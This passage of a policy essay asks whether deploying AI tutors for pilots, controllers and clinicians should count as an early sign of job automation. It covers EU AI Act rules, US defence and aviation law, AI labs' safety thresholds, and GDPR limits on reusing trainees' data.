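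The law here protects people's careers and rights, and its high-risk classification has little to do with autonomy, as a comparison with industrial control shows. AI used in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water is high-risk under this part of the Act if it is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) defines this as a component that directly protects people or equipment from physical harm. Systems that only improve efficiency don't qualify. If a power station had separate safety interlocks, an AI that moved the valves itself to save steam might not be high-risk, while one that marked the station's trainee operators could be.

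Some of the Act's toughest rules apply to training tools with no operating skill. The Act bans most software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. A debriefing tool that inferred anger from a trainee pilot's face could fall under this ban. The draft guidelines don't treat fatigue as an emotion, so a tool that detected only fatigue would carry less legal risk.

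The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for education, employment and infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws will follow in 2028. For civil aviation, EASA instead writes the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

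### American law and the laboratories' own thresholds

Congress has shown an interest in AI tutors as a way to train air traffic controllers. A 2024 law, reproduced in AGORA's *Securing Growth and Robust Leadership in American Aviation Act, Sec. 1028*, orders the FAA to study whether AI and other technologies could improve controllers' performance and shorten their training, if Congress funds the study. The FAA has to involve the controllers' union and report within a year. Section 1028 doesn't mention automating controllers' work or what should happen to trainees' data, although the union could raise both.

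The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

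A computer opponent with simulated missiles is not a weapon, so it needs no such review, however well it fights. If a company wanted to put the same software into an armed drone, the review would come before the drone entered formal development. That is fairly early, but the software might already have been fighting trainees for years.

The largest AI laboratories also set thresholds in their safety frameworks. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had thresholds for cyberattacks. None had one for flying aircraft, operating on patients or running a plant. The companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

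OpenAI's lower threshold for AI research is a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and its higher threshold includes a fully automated researcher. OpenAI therefore treated a form of assistance as a step towards replacement. But that assistant does research work itself, whereas many tutors can't do the work they teach. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The closest equivalent for an operator would be an AI that passed a trainee's exam.

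None of these laws, policies and frameworks treats the launch of an AI training system as a sign that autonomy is near.

### The case for counting tutors

Hardly anyone has argued in print about whether AI tutors should count as a capability milestone, so the arguments on both sides have to come mainly from the cases. TWZ came closest to arguing that they should when it suggested that simulator opponents like China's could help lead to uncrewed combat aircraft. Those opponents are software that fights, though, which makes them a stronger candidate for a milestone than a tutor.

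One argument for counting tutors as a milestone is that they give early warning. A weak signal can still be useful if it is easy to collect and misses few cases, as with a medical screening test that doctors follow up with a better one. In the invented example, a regulator who examined every profession with a tutor would look at 63 and find 9 of the 10 that mattered. If the regulator waited for AI to pass an exam, the warning might come too late to train staff or write rules. AI flew a real jet 28 months after it beat a pilot in simulated air combat.

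Training systems also face weaker scrutiny than operational ones. A company can let a highly skilled model train thousands of people without proving that the model can safely control anything, and outsiders may never learn how well it would do the job itself. A model could therefore show its skill in training before it flies a real aircraft, as happened with EpiSci's virtual enemy jet.

Lastly, a tutor used by thousands of trainees builds up records that its owner could use to develop an autonomous system. The industry already expects to combine data from training and work. A specialist quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says that machine learning could improve courses with "the large amount of data collected during training and operations". Once a company has combined the two for this purpose, it would be easy to use the same data to develop an autonomous system.

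### The case against

The simplest objection is that AI tutors are becoming common and many are shallow. If nearly every profession has one, the presence of a tutor is almost no evidence about which profession AI will replace next. A regulator who investigated every launch would mostly be looking at software that checks whether readings are within limits.

AI may also become autonomous without any specialised training data. The version of AMIE used with real patients in Boston ran on a general-purpose model with no extra medical training, and surgeons' training exercises make up only a small part of Open-H. A regulator watching tutors could miss a general model that learned a job from manuals, operational records and its own practice.

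Reporting duties could also do harm. If launching a tutor meant filing reports and answering questions about replacing workers, some companies would stay out of the market, and others would rename their tutors "debriefing aids". Trainees would lose cheap practice like that in the Air National Guard trial, and such practice might make them better overseers. EASA hasn't addressed this question directly, but its approach is consistent with this objection. Bailey quotes the agency as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", and in its 2026 paper EASA calls for scrutiny in proportion to risk.

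For tutors as a class, the case against counting deployment as a milestone is stronger than the case for it. A ratio near 1.5 doesn't justify much regulation, and the data argument is weak because so little of the data behind existing autonomous systems came from AI tutors. The argument about scrutiny holds up better because it concerns what outsiders don't know about a tutor's skill, which a regulator could ask about directly. Aviation regulators, who already approve flight simulators, could also ask the supplier of an AI tutor whether its software can do the exercises itself and, if so, how well it scores. Most suppliers could answer "no", but a "yes" would be much closer to an exam pass than deployment alone is.

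### Narrower triggers

No regulator has adopted a trigger based on passing an exam, reusing trainees' data or moving a model from training to operations. Each would be useful for a different purpose.

An exam pass is the best of them for forecasting. Carvell and colleagues come close to proposing it, since they want to talk to the regulator about using their framework in more formal safety assurance. To be a reliable trigger, the exam would have to run in a closed loop, have independent examiners, and use exercises that neither the AI nor its developers had seen, even on a retake. Developers would also need to register each attempt in advance, because an announced pass is much weaker evidence if the company tried 20 times. If the exam left out part of the human version, such as talking to pilots, whoever reports the result should say so prominently.

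A contract that lets a company reuse trainees' data would usually be a poor forecasting signal, because software suppliers commonly reserve the right to use customers' data to improve their products, and many have no plans to build autonomous systems. A clause that specifically allowed the company to train an operational system on the data would be more informative, but such contracts are rarely public.

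This trigger makes more sense as a protection for trainees. Unless a trainee gives fresh consent, a company normally has to pass the General Data Protection Regulation's test of compatible purposes. It has to consider:

- how closely the purposes are linked
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data are
- what the reuse could mean for the person
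- what safeguards it will use, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

When a company wants to reuse a student pilot's simulator records to build an autopilot, the close link between that purpose and flight training counts in its favour. The student's dependence on the school and the possible loss of future work count against it. The outcome is uncertain, but a company that promised to use the records only for teaching would have a weak case. Asking for consent doesn't fully solve the problem, since a trainee who fears failing the course may not feel free to refuse. The law treats scientific research more generously, so a university might be able to reuse records that a manufacturer couldn't. The United States has no general federal law like this, so the matter is mostly left to contracts and state law.

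In an EASA survey, aviation professionals' main concerns about AI included data protection and privacy, the limits of its performance, and the loss of human skills.

The AI Act will make some of this reuse easier to trace. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document where their training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. If developers had trained an operational system on trainees' records, a regulator could find out by reading this documentation. The public generally couldn't, and the regulator would find out when the system was nearly finished.

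Moving the same model from training into operations would be the clearest sign that a training system had contributed to autonomy. The milestone should apply when the part that chooses the operator's actions moves into the operational system with its trained parameters largely unchanged. Sharing a base model shouldn't be enough, because a tutor and a cockpit assistant might both run on the same commercial language model, as might thousands of unrelated products. A shared product name isn't evidence of such a move either, as EpiSci's Tactical AI shows.

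This event also comes too late to give much warning, because the company has already decided to use the model. Regulators can still use it to decide who should supervise the system. Controllers who learned from a model may share its blind spots, so if that model starts directing traffic, the employer could assign overseers who learned from someone else.
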